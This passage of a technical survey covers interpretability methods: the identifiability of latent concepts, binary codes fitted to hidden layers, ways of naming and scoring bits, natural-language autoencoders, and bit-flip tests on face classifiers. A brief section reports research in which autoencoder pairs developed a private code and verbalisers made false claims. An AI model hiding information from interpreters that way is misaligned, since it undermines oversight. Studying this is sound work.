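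### Continuous latent variables

Bits can be recoded in only finitely many ways, but real-valued latent variables can be recoded in infinitely many, the simplest of which are rotations. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* explains that in a linear model whose factors are uncorrelated Gaussians with equal variance, we can rotate the factors and undo the rotation in the mixing matrix without changing the distribution of the data.

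In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove a broader result about models of raw data such as images. A representation is disentangled if each of its variables follows one underlying factor, such as an object's colour. The theorem shows that, for two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations preserve their joint distribution while making every new variable depend on every old one. A decoder that first undoes the transformation produces the same images, so a method trained only on images can't distinguish the separate factors from the mixtures. The theorem doesn't cover bits, which have no density, but the XOR code is a small discrete counterpart. Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning separate factors without labels can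 work only with assumptions about both the model and the data.

They also trained more than 12,000 Gaussian variational autoencoders on seven image datasets, using six objectives, six penalty strengths per objective and 50 random seeds. They scored the models against the known factors. On average, the choice of objective explained 37 percent of the variance in the scores, and objective and penalty strength together 59 percent. The seed accounted for the remaining 41 percent. Neither the ELBO nor the reconstruction error reliably predicted which runs scored well.

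Settings chosen with labels also transferred poorly between datasets. A model with the best settings from one dataset did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7 percent of the time on the same dataset with a new seed, but only 59.3 percent of the time on a different dataset chosen at random. A researcher who tunes $\beta$ on one labelled layer therefore has little reason to trust the same value on another layer.

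As the penalty on dependence between latent variables grew, the sampled variables generally became less dependent on each other, but the means of the encoder's distributions became more dependent. Researchers usually interpret the means. In a binary model, the rounded code corresponds to these means, so it makes sense to measure dependence between the rounded bits that researchers will name, not between samples.

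### Whether a discrete latent space helps

Discreteness might be a useful assumption because a grid has far fewer symmetries than continuous space. Friede, Reimers and colleagues tested this on raw images in *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations* (2023). They replaced the Gaussian variables of a variational autoencoder with categorical ones and spaced each variable's categories evenly between 0 and 1. A Gaussian model can rotate two latent variables freely when their variances are equal, which can happen with factors such as horizontal and vertical position. Only rotations that line up with the axes map a grid onto itself. Each point's nearest neighbours also lie along the axes, and diagonal neighbours are at least $\sqrt2$ times as far away. A model that places similar images at neighbouring points therefore tends to align its variables with the factors.

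Across six datasets and six scores, the discrete model had a better median than the Gaussian model in 31 of 36 cases. On the best-versus-second-best score of Chen and colleagues, its median gain ranged from 50 to 336 percent on five datasets, but the Gaussian model did better on the sixth, a set of toy photographs called SmallNORB. The plain discrete model's absolute scores were still low, with medians between 8.5 and 28.8 percent. Adding a penalty on dependence raised the median on every dataset, with the highest reaching 42.4 percent.

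Friede and colleagues also found a way to choose among runs without using labels. They compared the ELBO before and after rounding the relaxed variables, and runs with a smaller gap usually had better-separated factors. Choosing runs by this gap gave scores 22 percent above the median on average, although they caution that the correlation isn't strong.

The neighbour argument partly applies to bits. Suppose the encoder occasionally gets one bit wrong. A mistake in $a$ moves the reconstruction by a squared distance of 4 in the intended code from the first table, but by 5 in the XOR code, where it changes both concepts. An uncertain encoder can therefore break the tie in favour of $(a,b)$, but this advantage vanishes as the encoder becomes certain, which is when the bits are easiest to interpret.

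*Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) likewise found that discrete latent variables separate factors better than continuous ones. But in the hardest settings, neither its method nor earlier ones separated factors acceptably by the paper's own standard. It suggests that real factors depend on one another and that some are discrete and others continuous. Both problems would affect hidden layers too, and neither paper's experiments involved a target network.

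### Theorems for discrete concepts

Several recent theorems allow concepts to depend on one another and use some other property to determine them. In *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models*, Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024) model raw data, such as an image, as generated by discrete concepts (a dog's breed or the shape of its eyes) together with continuous attributes (lighting or angle). In their first step, they assume that the image determines all of these variables, that the continuous attributes vary without gaps, and that the image changes continuously with them. Each combination of concepts then has its own region of possible images, and the regions don't touch. The region identifies the combination, but only up to an arbitrary relabelling, so the XOR problem remains.

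The next step rules out the XOR code by requiring that the parts of the image one concept affects are never a subset of the parts another affects. Suppose "smiling" affects only the mouth and "eyeglasses" affects only the eyes. In the XOR code, the mouth depends only on $a$, while the eyes depend on both $a$ and $c$. The parts affected by $c$ are then a subset of those affected by $a$, which violates the condition. The theorem also forbids redundant latent variables and requires every combination of concepts to have positive probability. The dataset without bearded women violates this last requirement. Under these assumptions, the data determine the concepts up to their order and the names of their values. A second theorem shows that, under further conditions on the causal graph, higher-level concepts that explain why the lower ones are correlated can also be recovered, although some graphs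 remain indistinguishable.

Kong and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with known graphs. On nine graphs, their method's F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) were 0.93 to 0.98, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for an earlier method that can't represent higher-level concepts. They also relate the theory to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, but say it gives no direct guarantee for them. Applying the theorem to a hidden layer would mean treating hidden units as the parts of the image. If every concept affects every unit, as can easily happen in a fully connected layer, the subset condition fails.

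Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove a result about activations, specifically the final-layer vector from which a language model predicts the next token. They assume that discrete concepts, with any dependence among them, generate both the preceding text and the next token. Their main approximation is

$$h(x)\approx A\,\big[\ln p(\text{concepts}=s_i\mid x)\big]_i+b,$$

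where $x$ is the text, $s_i$ runs through every joint combination of concept values, and $A$ and $b$ are a fixed matrix and vector. The activation is then a linear function of the log-probabilities of the combinations. The result assumes that the model predicts optimally and that its output vectors for different tokens span the whole activation space. It also assumes that the text and next token almost determine the concepts, and that replacing one next token with another barely changes the concepts' probabilities.

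In simulations with random causal graphs, linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately as the number of observed variables grew, as the theory predicts. Liu and colleagues also tested real models on 27 binary concepts, using pairs of texts that differ in only one concept. In models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families, the difference vector for each concept aligned with the linear classifier for that concept and much less with the classifiers for other concepts. This fits the theorem but is a weak test of it, because unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

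The theorem also does not resolve the XOR ambiguity. With two binary concepts, $A$ multiplies a list of four log-probabilities. Replacing $b$ with $c$ only reorders the list, and reordering the columns of $A$ to match leaves the product unchanged. The activation may therefore determine how likely each combination is without determining how to divide the combinations into concepts.

*Concept Component Analysis* goes further and approximates the activation as a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of individual concepts. Its theorem also concerns language-model activations and needs similar conditions, including that the text leaves almost no uncertainty about the concepts. These conditions refer only to joint combinations, so if they hold for $(a,b)$ they also hold for $(a,c)$. The paper describes undoing the mixture as ill-posed, with many possible solutions, especially when there are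 more concepts than entries in the activation. It therefore adds a sparsity penalty that allows only a few concepts to be probable at once. Any uniqueness comes from this sparsity assumption, and theories of sparse dictionaries support uniqueness only under further conditions.

The penalty applies to probabilities rather than log-probabilities, because a log-probability of zero means a concept is certainly present. On the same 27 concepts, the best version's features had correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80 with supervised estimates, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. On 113 classification tasks with few labelled examples, the best version's advantage was not statistically significant. The correlations suggest the method finds better directions, but they don't show those directions are the only ones that fit.

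Both theorems also complicate the case for representing concepts as bits. Even if a concept such as the past tense is either present or absent in the text, the activation would contain a graded quantity, the logarithm of the concept's probability. A bit can record which value is more likely but not how strong the evidence is.

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, work with causal structure instead of a distribution of activations. They start from a graph of which low-level variables, such as hidden units, directly affect which others. Let $G_{ij}$ be 1 if unit $i$ affects unit $j$. They look for a smaller number of factors such that

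$$G_{ij}=\bigvee_k\,(Q_{ik}\wedge R_{jk}),$$

which means that $i$ affects $j$ exactly when some factor $k$ has $i$ among its inputs and $j$ among its outputs. If units 1 and 2 both affect units 3 and 4, for instance, one factor accounts for all four connections.

A Boolean factorisation like this can have several solutions. Saulus and colleagues therefore assume that each factor has at least one input unit and one output unit that it shares with no other factor. These units, called anchors, need not be known in advance. Under this assumption, the factors are determined up to simple changes of labelling, and they form a higher-level causal model that correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the units. Saulus and colleagues tested the approach on simulations with known factors, and also examined a network trained on arithmetic, for which the correct factors are unknown.

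The zeros and ones here describe connections, and the factors need not be binary. The method also needs a sparse graph, because in a fully connected network every unit affects every unit in the next layer, and a single factor then explains all the connections between two layers. Factors that match concepts could appear only after weak connections are set to zero.

### Checking the assumptions on a real layer

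Researchers can test some of these assumptions directly, as the next table shows.

| Assumption | Test | Limit of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Concept vectors add up | Compare linear and deep decoders at the same rate on held-out activations | Similar errors show that some additive code fits, not that its bits have names |
| No concept vector is a weighted sum of others | Compute the rank of the decoder's matrix | Covers only the vectors the model found |
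| All combinations occur | Count the four combinations for each pair of labels or bits | With forty bits, most full codes will never appear |
| Concepts are independent | Measure the dependence between human labels | Says nothing about unlabelled concepts |
| A language model's output vectors span its final layer | Compute the rank from its weights | Applies only to the theorems about next-token prediction |
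| The input determines the concepts | Check how often people agree on the labels | People may use information that the network lacks |

Dependence between the fitted bits is a poor substitute for dependence between the labels, because training with a factorised prior pushes the bits towards independence even when the concepts are correlated. For the faces above, "beard" and "clean-shaven man" are less dependent on each other than "male" and "beard" are.

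The parallelogram gives a more specific test for any two bits. We average the activations for each of the four combinations, then check whether the averages for "neither" and "both" have the same sum as the averages for "only the first" and "only the second". If the sums differ but match after we replace one bit with the XOR of the two, the recoded pair better describes an additive layer. The test needs enough examples of all four combinations. It also can't distinguish two codes that imply exactly the same distribution of activations, which requires outside information such as labels or the effects of interventions.

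### Agreement across seeds

If the data and the model's assumptions determine the bits, every run that reaches the optimum must find the same bits, apart from their order and which value means "on". If runs differ beyond that, either the data and assumptions don't determine the bits or some runs didn't reach the optimum.

A fair comparison of two runs has to count two bits as a match even if they disagree on 98 percent of activations, because one may be the other with 0 and 1 swapped. It also has to allow for chance agreement. Two unrelated bits that are each on 10 percent of the time agree on 82 percent of activations, so correlation is a better measure than raw agreement. A bit with no partner in another run may equal the XOR of two bits there, which is worth checking because 40 bits give only 780 pairs. A match would identify the ambiguity behind the difference.

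Agreement between runs is not enough, because all the runs share the same data, objective and architecture. In the example of the bearded men, "beard" and "clean-shaven man" have the lowest rate in every run, so well-trained runs would agree with one another without having a bit for "male". Similarly, every run in the earlier brightness example would split the range near the middle.

Refitting the model with different assumptions as well as a different seed is a stronger test. A researcher can change the prior or the number of bits, or use a dataset in which the concepts are less correlated. For example, adding bearded women to the photographs could break up the stable but unintended pair, while changing only the seed would not.

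## Giving the bits human names

Naming the bits is a separate inference from training them, and it can go wrong in its own ways. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sparse autoencoder's loss would be just as low if nobody could interpret its features, and the same is true of a binary code.

A bit's name can be tested on new inputs. If bit 12 means "smiling", it should be on for new photographs of people smiling and off for the rest. Researchers can find names by comparing the bits with labelled data, or by asking people or a language model to describe the inputs that switch a bit on. They can also supply the names during training.

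### Scoring one bit against one label

Suppose researchers have labels for 10,000 activations that they kept out of training. A concept is present in 500 of them, a bit is on for 600, and the two overlap in 400.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit on | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Bit off | 100 | 9,300 | 9,400 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of "on" activations that have the concept, and recall is the share of activations with the concept for which the bit is on. F1 combines them and is high only when both are:

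$$\text{precision}=\frac{400}{600}=0.67,\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{400}{500}=0.80,\qquad F_1=\frac{2\times 0.67\times 0.80}{0.67+0.80}=0.73.$$

Accuracy, the share of activations on which the bit and the label agree, is 97 percent. This overstates how well the bit matches the label, because a bit that is never on would have 95 percent accuracy by agreeing with the label on all 9,500 activations without the concept, even though its recall and F1 would be zero.

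Mutual information measures how much knowing the bit reduces uncertainty about the concept $c$:

$$I(z_k;c)=\sum_{z_k,\,c}p(z_k,c)\,\ln\frac{p(z_k,c)}{p(z_k)\,p(c)}.$$

In the example, the mutual information is 0.105 nats, about 53 percent of the concept's entropy of 0.199. Inverting the bit, so that it is on wherever it is now off, would leave the mutual information unchanged but reduce F1 to 0.02. Since it is arbitrary which state is labeled 1, researchers should score each bit both as it is and inverted, keep the better result and record whether the bit was inverted. Inverting the bit is safer than inverting the concept, because if 95 percent of photographs show no eyeglasses, a bit that is always on has an F1 of 0.97 for "no eyeglasses".

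*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) checked 18 scores that researchers use for such comparisons. One test randomly deletes half of a concept's labels, making the concept too narrow, and the other adds labels, making it too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests. Only five passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve, and intersection over union (IoU), which divides the 400 overlapping cases above by the 700 where the bit is on or the concept is present. Accuracy failed because it falls too little when labels are deleted. For a bit that perfectly tracks the concept's 500 cases, deleting half the labels lowers accuracy only from 100 to 97.5 percent, but lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67.

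Precision and recall also fail when used alone. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to pets, tested on two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Precision is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", and recall is perfect for "pet", "dog" and "cat". (They swap the two terms because they ask how well the concept predicts the neuron.) F1 and IoU are highest for "pet".

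### Matching many bits to many concepts

If we match each concept to its highest-scoring bit, one bit that responds to facial hair may count as a match for "beard", "moustache" and "goatee". One-to-one assignment prevents this by using each bit and each concept at most once and choosing the pairs with the highest total score. Suppose bit 1 scores 0.80 for "beard" and 0.75 for "moustache", while bit 2 scores 0.70 for "beard" and 0.10 for "moustache". Choosing the highest-scoring pair first gives a total of $0.80+0.10=0.90$, but pairing bit 1 with "moustache" and bit 2 with "beard" gives $0.75+0.70=1.45$. One-to-one assignment is a fair way to count how many concepts a model has recovered, but it isn't always the best way to name a bit. Here it names bit 1 "moustache" although "beard" fits better, so researchers should publish all the scores along with the assignment. They also need a minimum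 score, or the procedure will pair unrelated leftover bits and concepts.

Comparing many bits with many labels produces some good matches by chance. Forty bits and 40 labels make 1,600 pairs, and if no bit were related to any label, about 80 pairs would appear significant at the 5 percent level. The problem is worse when a concept is rare and the sample is small. Suppose 5 of 100 photographs contain a hat, and a model has 2,000 bits that each switch on at random in 5 percent of photographs. About two of those bits will be on for at least three of the five hats, typically with an F1 near 0.47. On new photographs, their F1 would be about 0.05.

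Knauer and Rodner (2026) ran into this problem in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, which studies TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They compared its 2,304 neurons with diagnostic codes from hospital records. For each of four prediction tasks, they picked the neuron and code with the best combination of a strong association between the two and little association between the neuron and other codes, then corrected the p-value for the number of pairs they had searched. The best pair was significant on two tasks (p = 0.000002 and 0.006) but not on the other two (p = 0.89 and 1.00). The neuron in the pair with p = 1.00 carried more information about "transport accidents" than any other neuron in the network, but that alone doesn't show that it represents them, because some neuron must rank first for any code.

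The correction doesn't always change the conclusion. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) tested whether neurons chosen for a concept steered a model's output towards that concept better than random sets of the same size. The difference was significant for 43 of 72 labels before correction and 42 after.

For bits, the most direct remedy is to repeat the search with shuffled labels. Researchers shuffle the labels among the photographs but keep each photograph's labels together. The concepts stay as common and as correlated with each other as before, and lose only their connection with the bits. Researchers then rerun the whole search, including the flips and the assignment, and record the best score. After a few hundred shuffles, they can require a real match to beat 95 percent of those best scores. With text, they should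 shuffle whole documents instead of single tokens, because neighbouring tokens tend to share both bits and labels.

Besides shuffling the labels, researchers should choose a name on one set of inputs, report its score on held-out inputs, and fix the list of permitted names before looking at the codes. Otherwise, someone who notices that bit 7 is on for a few dogs, a green car and a tennis court can invent a category to fit. The comparison with an untrained network is still necessary, because that network may also yield a bit that tracks brightness and easily beats the shuffled labels.

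### From Network Dissection to concept induction

Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) set the pattern for this kind of matching. It compared the image regions where a unit was most active with the regions that people had labelled, and counted the unit as a detector if the IoU exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass it when they share about 8 percent of their area (an F1 of 0.08). Bau et al. report that using other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so the counts are more useful for comparing networks than for judging whether any single name is right.

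Online workers also checked the names. They saw the 15 image patches that most strongly activated each unit of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and judged whether the name described most of them. Among units that people could interpret, the workers accepted 37 percent of the automatic names in the first convolutional layer and 71 percent in the fifth. They accepted 82 and 91 percent of the names written by people. Part of the gap in the early layers came from the vocabulary, which had few words for simple colours and textures. In the fourth layer, the method named one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Both names may fit the same patches, and choosing between them would require pictures of other horizontal lines, such as window blinds or a staircase.

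Concept induction uses a much larger vocabulary. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) searched a hierarchy of about two million classes for descriptions that fit the images that activate a neuron but not the images that don't. It then searched Google Images for each description and tested the neuron on the resulting pictures. Of 20 neurons whose descriptions passed an initial check, 19 responded significantly more strongly to held-out pictures for their own description than to pictures for other descriptions.

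*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) compared names from concept induction with names from GPT-4 and CLIP-Dissect, which chooses names using a model trained on images and text.

| Method | Neurons with a confirmed name | Distinct names |
|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 |

Concept induction found the most varied names, but GPT-4 named more neurons. All three counts depend on a lenient test, which a neuron can pass by responding more strongly to its own concept even if it also responds to many others. The "crosswalk" neuron was active for 29 percent of the pictures retrieved for other names. If crosswalks appeared in 5 percent of photographs and the neuron detected every one, only about 15 percent of the photographs that activated it would contain a crosswalk.

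A higher activation threshold makes a neuron's label more precise. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) reports that 43 percent of unrelated Google pictures activated the neuron for "building" at all, but only 12 percent activated it above a 20 percent threshold and 2 percent above a 40 percent threshold. Researchers can't make a bit more precise this way, because its threshold is part of the fitted model.

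### Descriptions from people and language models

Labelled data can only provide names for concepts that somebody has already annotated. The alternative is to show people inputs for which a bit is on and ask what the inputs have in common. With neurons and sparse autoencoders, researchers usually show the inputs with the strongest activations, but for a bit the natural choice is a random sample of the inputs for which it is on.

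People also need to see examples where the bit is off. Oikarinen and colleagues show that asking raters whether a name fits the activating inputs measures only what is called precision here, so "animal" would pass as a name for the pet neuron even though it is too broad. The most useful "off" examples are near misses, whose other bits match those of "on" examples as closely as possible. Someone who has seen none of these examples can then use the written description to predict the bit on new inputs, and an F1 score can be computed from those predictions in the same way as from labels.

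A language model can do both jobs at much lower cost. In 2023, OpenAI researchers automated the procedure for neurons in GPT-2. One model wrote a description of a neuron, and another used it to predict the neuron's activation. As Šekrst and Geld recount, the researchers warned that a score based on these predictions can't distinguish a description of what a neuron responds to from a description of something correlated with it. A bit for snow might be named "ski resort" and score well until it is tested on images of snow without ski resorts, such as photographs of Antarctica.

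A low score is also ambiguous, because the bit may respond to an incoherent mixture of things, or it may respond to something sensible that the language model described badly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* therefore adapts existing tests so that they need no written description, and compares the results with human judgements. In a simple test of this kind for a binary code, a judge would see four inputs with the bit on and one with it off, in random order, and pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time, so a judge who does much better has recognised what the bit responds to, even if they cannot put it into words.

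### Split, merged and nameless bits

A bit with a mediocre F1 may still have a simple relationship to a concept. Suppose two bits split a concept, so that each is on for a different half of its examples and off for everything else. Each bit then has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Now suppose a single bit merges two equally common concepts that never occur together, so that it is on whenever either is present and off otherwise. For each concept, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, which also gives an F1 of 0.67. Researchers need to see precision and recall separately to distinguish splitting from merging.

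Splitting a concept across two bits is often harmless. If the bits for "pet" turn out to be "dog" and "cat", researchers can use those narrower names. If no narrower names fit, they can test whether the concept is present when either bit is on. Checking every pair of 40 bits against 40 labels takes 31,200 comparisons, and researchers have to include the same pairs when they repeat the search on shuffled labels.

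Merging is harder to deal with, because no combination of names turns "dog or car" into one idea. Whether a bit counts as merged depends partly on the language. The rule "dog or cat" is no simpler than "dog or car", but people can call it "pet". Knauer and Rodner note that a layer can't give each concept its own perpendicular direction when there are more independent concepts than neurons, so neurons often respond to several. Their best neurons scored at most 0.73 on a scale where 1 means a neuron is associated with only one of the tested concepts.

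Some bits match no labelled concept. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit scores badly if it detects something that people would understand but the labelled data don't include. A bit may also track a pattern that has no common name, such as a particular combination of lighting and camera angle, or it may be the XOR of two familiar concepts, or just noise. If the bit reappears across seeds and judges can find the odd one out, it is worth giving a longer description. If it fails both tests, it is better to leave it numbered than to give it the closest available name.

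### Names built into training

Researchers can avoid the matching problem by deciding in advance which latent variable each name belongs to. Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022), in *The Conceptual VAE*, did this with pictures of coloured shapes. Each picture had four labels, such as "blue, small, circle, top", and the model had a latent variable for each of colour, size, shape and position. Instead of one prior for all inputs, every label has its own learned prior, and the objective becomes

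$$\mathbb E_q\big[\ln p(x\mid z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid c)\big),$$

where $x$ is the picture and $c$ its labels. The rate is therefore low only if the encoder places a blue shape close to the prior for "blue". To classify a new picture, the model chooses the label whose prior has the smallest divergence from the encoder's output.

After training on 3,000 pictures, the model correctly labelled 97 to 100 percent of 300 test pictures, depending on the property. Shaikh and colleagues also trained a version on 12,000 pictures with only one of the four labels on each. This version was harder to train, but its accuracy was still 100 percent for colour and shape, 95 percent for size and 92 percent for position. When they used all the colours of the rainbow, the model usually arranged them in the right order, even though the labels didn't include the order.

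Shaikh and colleagues use Gaussian latent variables and simple images, but the idea also applies to bits fitted to a hidden layer. The prior for an "eyeglasses" bit could be 0.95 for photographs with the label and 0.05 for those without. If the encoder is certain of the bit, the rate is 0.05 nats when the bit agrees with the label and 3.00 nats when it disagrees. With $\beta=1$, contradicting the label therefore lowers the loss only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 2.94 nats. Missing labels are also easier to handle with bits. Shaikh and colleagues had to estimate the rate for unlabelled properties from 1,000 samples, because a mixture of Gaussians has no simple formula for the divergence. A mixture of two Bernoulli distributions is another Bernoulli distribution, so the exact formula still works for bits.

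Once labels have shaped the encoder, a match between a bit and a human concept is no longer a discovery. A good "eyeglasses" bit is then the same kind of evidence as a good probe, because that division might not have emerged from the layer without the labels. A reasonable compromise is to assign some bits to known concepts and leave others free. Shaikh and colleagues included two unassigned variables for a similar purpose, and one of them captured some information about size.

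### Describing activations directly in words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced autoencoders that encode activations as text instead of bits. One copy of the target language model, the verbaliser, writes a short description of an activation. A second copy, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector. Both first train on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction and penalises it for drifting too far from its earlier writing style. On three Claude models, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

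The description replaces the code, and its symbols already have meanings, so nobody has to name them afterwards. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser made false claims about the input text at a "substantial rate", which stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. For example, one description of a text on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

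Accurate reconstruction is weak evidence for any single claim. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested a published natural-language autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B whose reconstructions scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. He replaced 1,517 specific claims with false ones, one at a time. Only about 2 percent of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. He treats this figure as a lower bound because the test is insensitive. A similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Still, the general topic seems to account for most of the score.

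Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reached a similar conclusion by testing whether the reconstructor could pick the correct description of an activation. It picked correctly in all 320 comparisons when the alternatives described other activations. When the alternative was a fluent description containing one false claim, it picked correctly only 60.2 percent of the time, which is compatible with guessing given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points. That figure may slightly understate the method's accuracy, since Denamganaï treated the verbaliser's own text as the true description, and some of those texts probably contained errors.

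A verbaliser and reconstructor could also develop a private code, much as relaxed bits can carry information in values between zero and one. In a synthetic setting, Dingeto found such a code in all five standard training runs. The reconstruction depended on false wording, and most of the effect disappeared with a separately trained reconstructor. The larger systems show little sign of a private code so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions and translated them into French with only a small loss of accuracy, and Denamganaï's rewrites had a similarly small effect.

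In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used another language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Fifty steps of this at the end of training made the claims substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout training made the descriptions vague. For example, a notice about gift cards and Korean classes at Cornell was described as an "academic event or presentation announcement", which is hard to call false but not very informative.

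Unlike named bits, these descriptions can express degrees, relationships and ideas outside a fixed list. But the verbaliser writes a new text for every activation, so researchers have no single variable whose precision and recall they can measure over 10,000 cases. The descriptions could still help researchers name bits. A theme that appears often when bit 12 is on and rarely when it is off would be a good candidate for the bit's name, since themes are the more reliable part of the descriptions. Researchers could then test that name on labelled data.

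## Changing bits in image classifiers

A bit can match a concept on nearly every held-out photograph and still have no effect on the classifier's output. An early example comes from *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018), which fits autoencoders to several layers of VGG16, a standard image classifier, and measures how much each learned feature affects the classification. On photographs of people, one feature clearly responded to feet, but its average effect on the output was very low. Another responded to a person's outline, and in the photograph shown it had the largest effect of any feature, at 0.13. Researchers can find such differences only by changing the features and running the rest of the network.

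### The flip, step by step

For a binary code, the procedure is short. Here `rest` stands for the layers of the target network that come after $h$.

```
for each held-out input:
    h  = activation of the chosen layer
    z  = encoder(h), rounded to zeros and ones
    z1 = z with bit k flipped

    h0 = decoder(z)       (decoded, not flipped)
    h1 = decoder(z1)      (decoded, flipped)

    reconstruction effect = rest(h0) - rest(h)
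    flip effect           = rest(h1) - rest(h0)

average the flip effects, keeping 0-to-1 and 1-to-0 flips separate
```

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.88 of "smiling". Encoding and decoding the hidden activation lowers the probability to 0.77, and flipping bit 12 before decoding lowers it to 0.43. The effect of the flip is $0.43 - 0.77 = -0.34$. Comparing with the original activation instead would give $-0.45$, which includes $-0.11$ from the decoder's errors. With that comparison, even a bit that the decoder ignores would appear to have an effect of $-0.11$.

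*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) makes both comparisons, but with generated images instead of activations. Its first measure is the difference between the classifier's scores on two generated images that differ only in a labelled concept. Its second measure, for particular images such as those the classifier gets wrong, is the score on the original image minus the score on a generated counterfactual. Reconstruction error therefore affects the second measure but cancels out of the first. The procedure above avoids this problem for particular images too, because it decodes each image's code twice.

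Researchers can also add the difference $h_1-h_0$ to the original activation, which keeps the information missing from the code. *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) eliminates reconstruction error by using an invertible network, so every edited description corresponds to exactly one activation. But an invertible map needs real-valued variables, since $K$ bits cannot hold every detail of a real vector.

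If the decoder is linear and only one linear layer follows $h$, we can calculate the effect of turning on a bit without any photographs, because it is the same for every input. Turning on bit $k$ changes the classifier's score (before the sigmoid) by $r^\top w_k$, where $w_k$ is the vector the bit adds and $r$ is the layer's weight vector. With more layers after $h$, the effect of a flip can depend on the rest of the activation.

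### Flipping the codes of face classifiers

Gat and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of several CelebA labels and reported measurements for "smiling", "attractive" and "big lips". They fitted a binary variational autoencoder to each classifier's last hidden layer. The encoder has four linear layers with ReLU activations and dropout, and the decoder mirrors it. Training uses squared error and Gumbel-Softmax samples.

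The paper prints its loss, which should be the negative ELBO, as

$$-\mathbb E_q\big[\ln p(h\mid z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid h)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The second minus sign should be a plus. As written, the loss would reward the encoder for moving away from the prior, so the minus is probably a misprint. The main text doesn't give the number of bits or the prior probabilities, which makes it hard to judge how much information the codes could carry.

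It is also unclear how much of the code they flipped. One passage describes "a single flip that shifts the predicted class", but the results refer to flipping the discrete representation, which suggests they flipped the whole code. The table shows these results in percent.

| Classifier | Accuracy, original activation | Accuracy, decoded activation | Same prediction from both | Prediction changes after the flip |
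|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 92.10 | 91.80 | 98.08 | 98.86 |
| Attractive | 79.08 | 78.66 | 95.98 | 97.08 |
| Big lips | 85.20 | 80.33 | 89.70 | 92.13 |

If Gat and colleagues flipped every bit, we can learn little about concepts from the last column. With a linear decoder, flipping the whole code moves the activation from $h_0$ to $h_1=2c-h_0$, on the opposite side of the central point $c=b+\tfrac12\sum_k w_k$. If the classifier's last layer gives every class a score of zero at $c$, the flip reverses the sign of every score and so changes every prediction, whatever the individual bits stand for. Their decoder isn't linear, so this argument doesn't apply exactly, but it shows how a rate near 100 percent could arise without any bit having a clear meaning.

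The paper doesn't specify whether the last column compares the prediction after changing bits with the original prediction or the decoded one. This matters most for "big lips", where decoding alone changes the prediction for 10.3 percent of photographs. If the column uses the original, the reversal rate relative to the decoded prediction could be anywhere from 82 to 98 percent. The paper also doesn't compare these changes with random changes of the same size or with another method, so we don't know how many predictions an arbitrary change would reverse.

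The paper also shows 12 examples with their probabilities. According to the caption, the classifier predicted the opposite class for all of them, but in one "big lips" example the probability only rises from 0.18 to 0.42, which wouldn't change the class at the usual cut-off of 0.5.

### Reading concepts from generated faces

Gat and colleagues turned decoded activations into pictures and looked at how the pictures changed after flipping a bit. They trained the image generator only after freezing the autoencoder, so that details needed for drawing faces could not influence the bits.

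A generator might draw on different parts of the activation than the classifier does. To discourage this, the training objective has an extra term, which uses a measure called functional Fisher information. For one hidden unit and a function $g$ that depends on it, this is

$$\mathbb E_u\!\left[\frac{g'(u)^2}{g(u)}\right],$$

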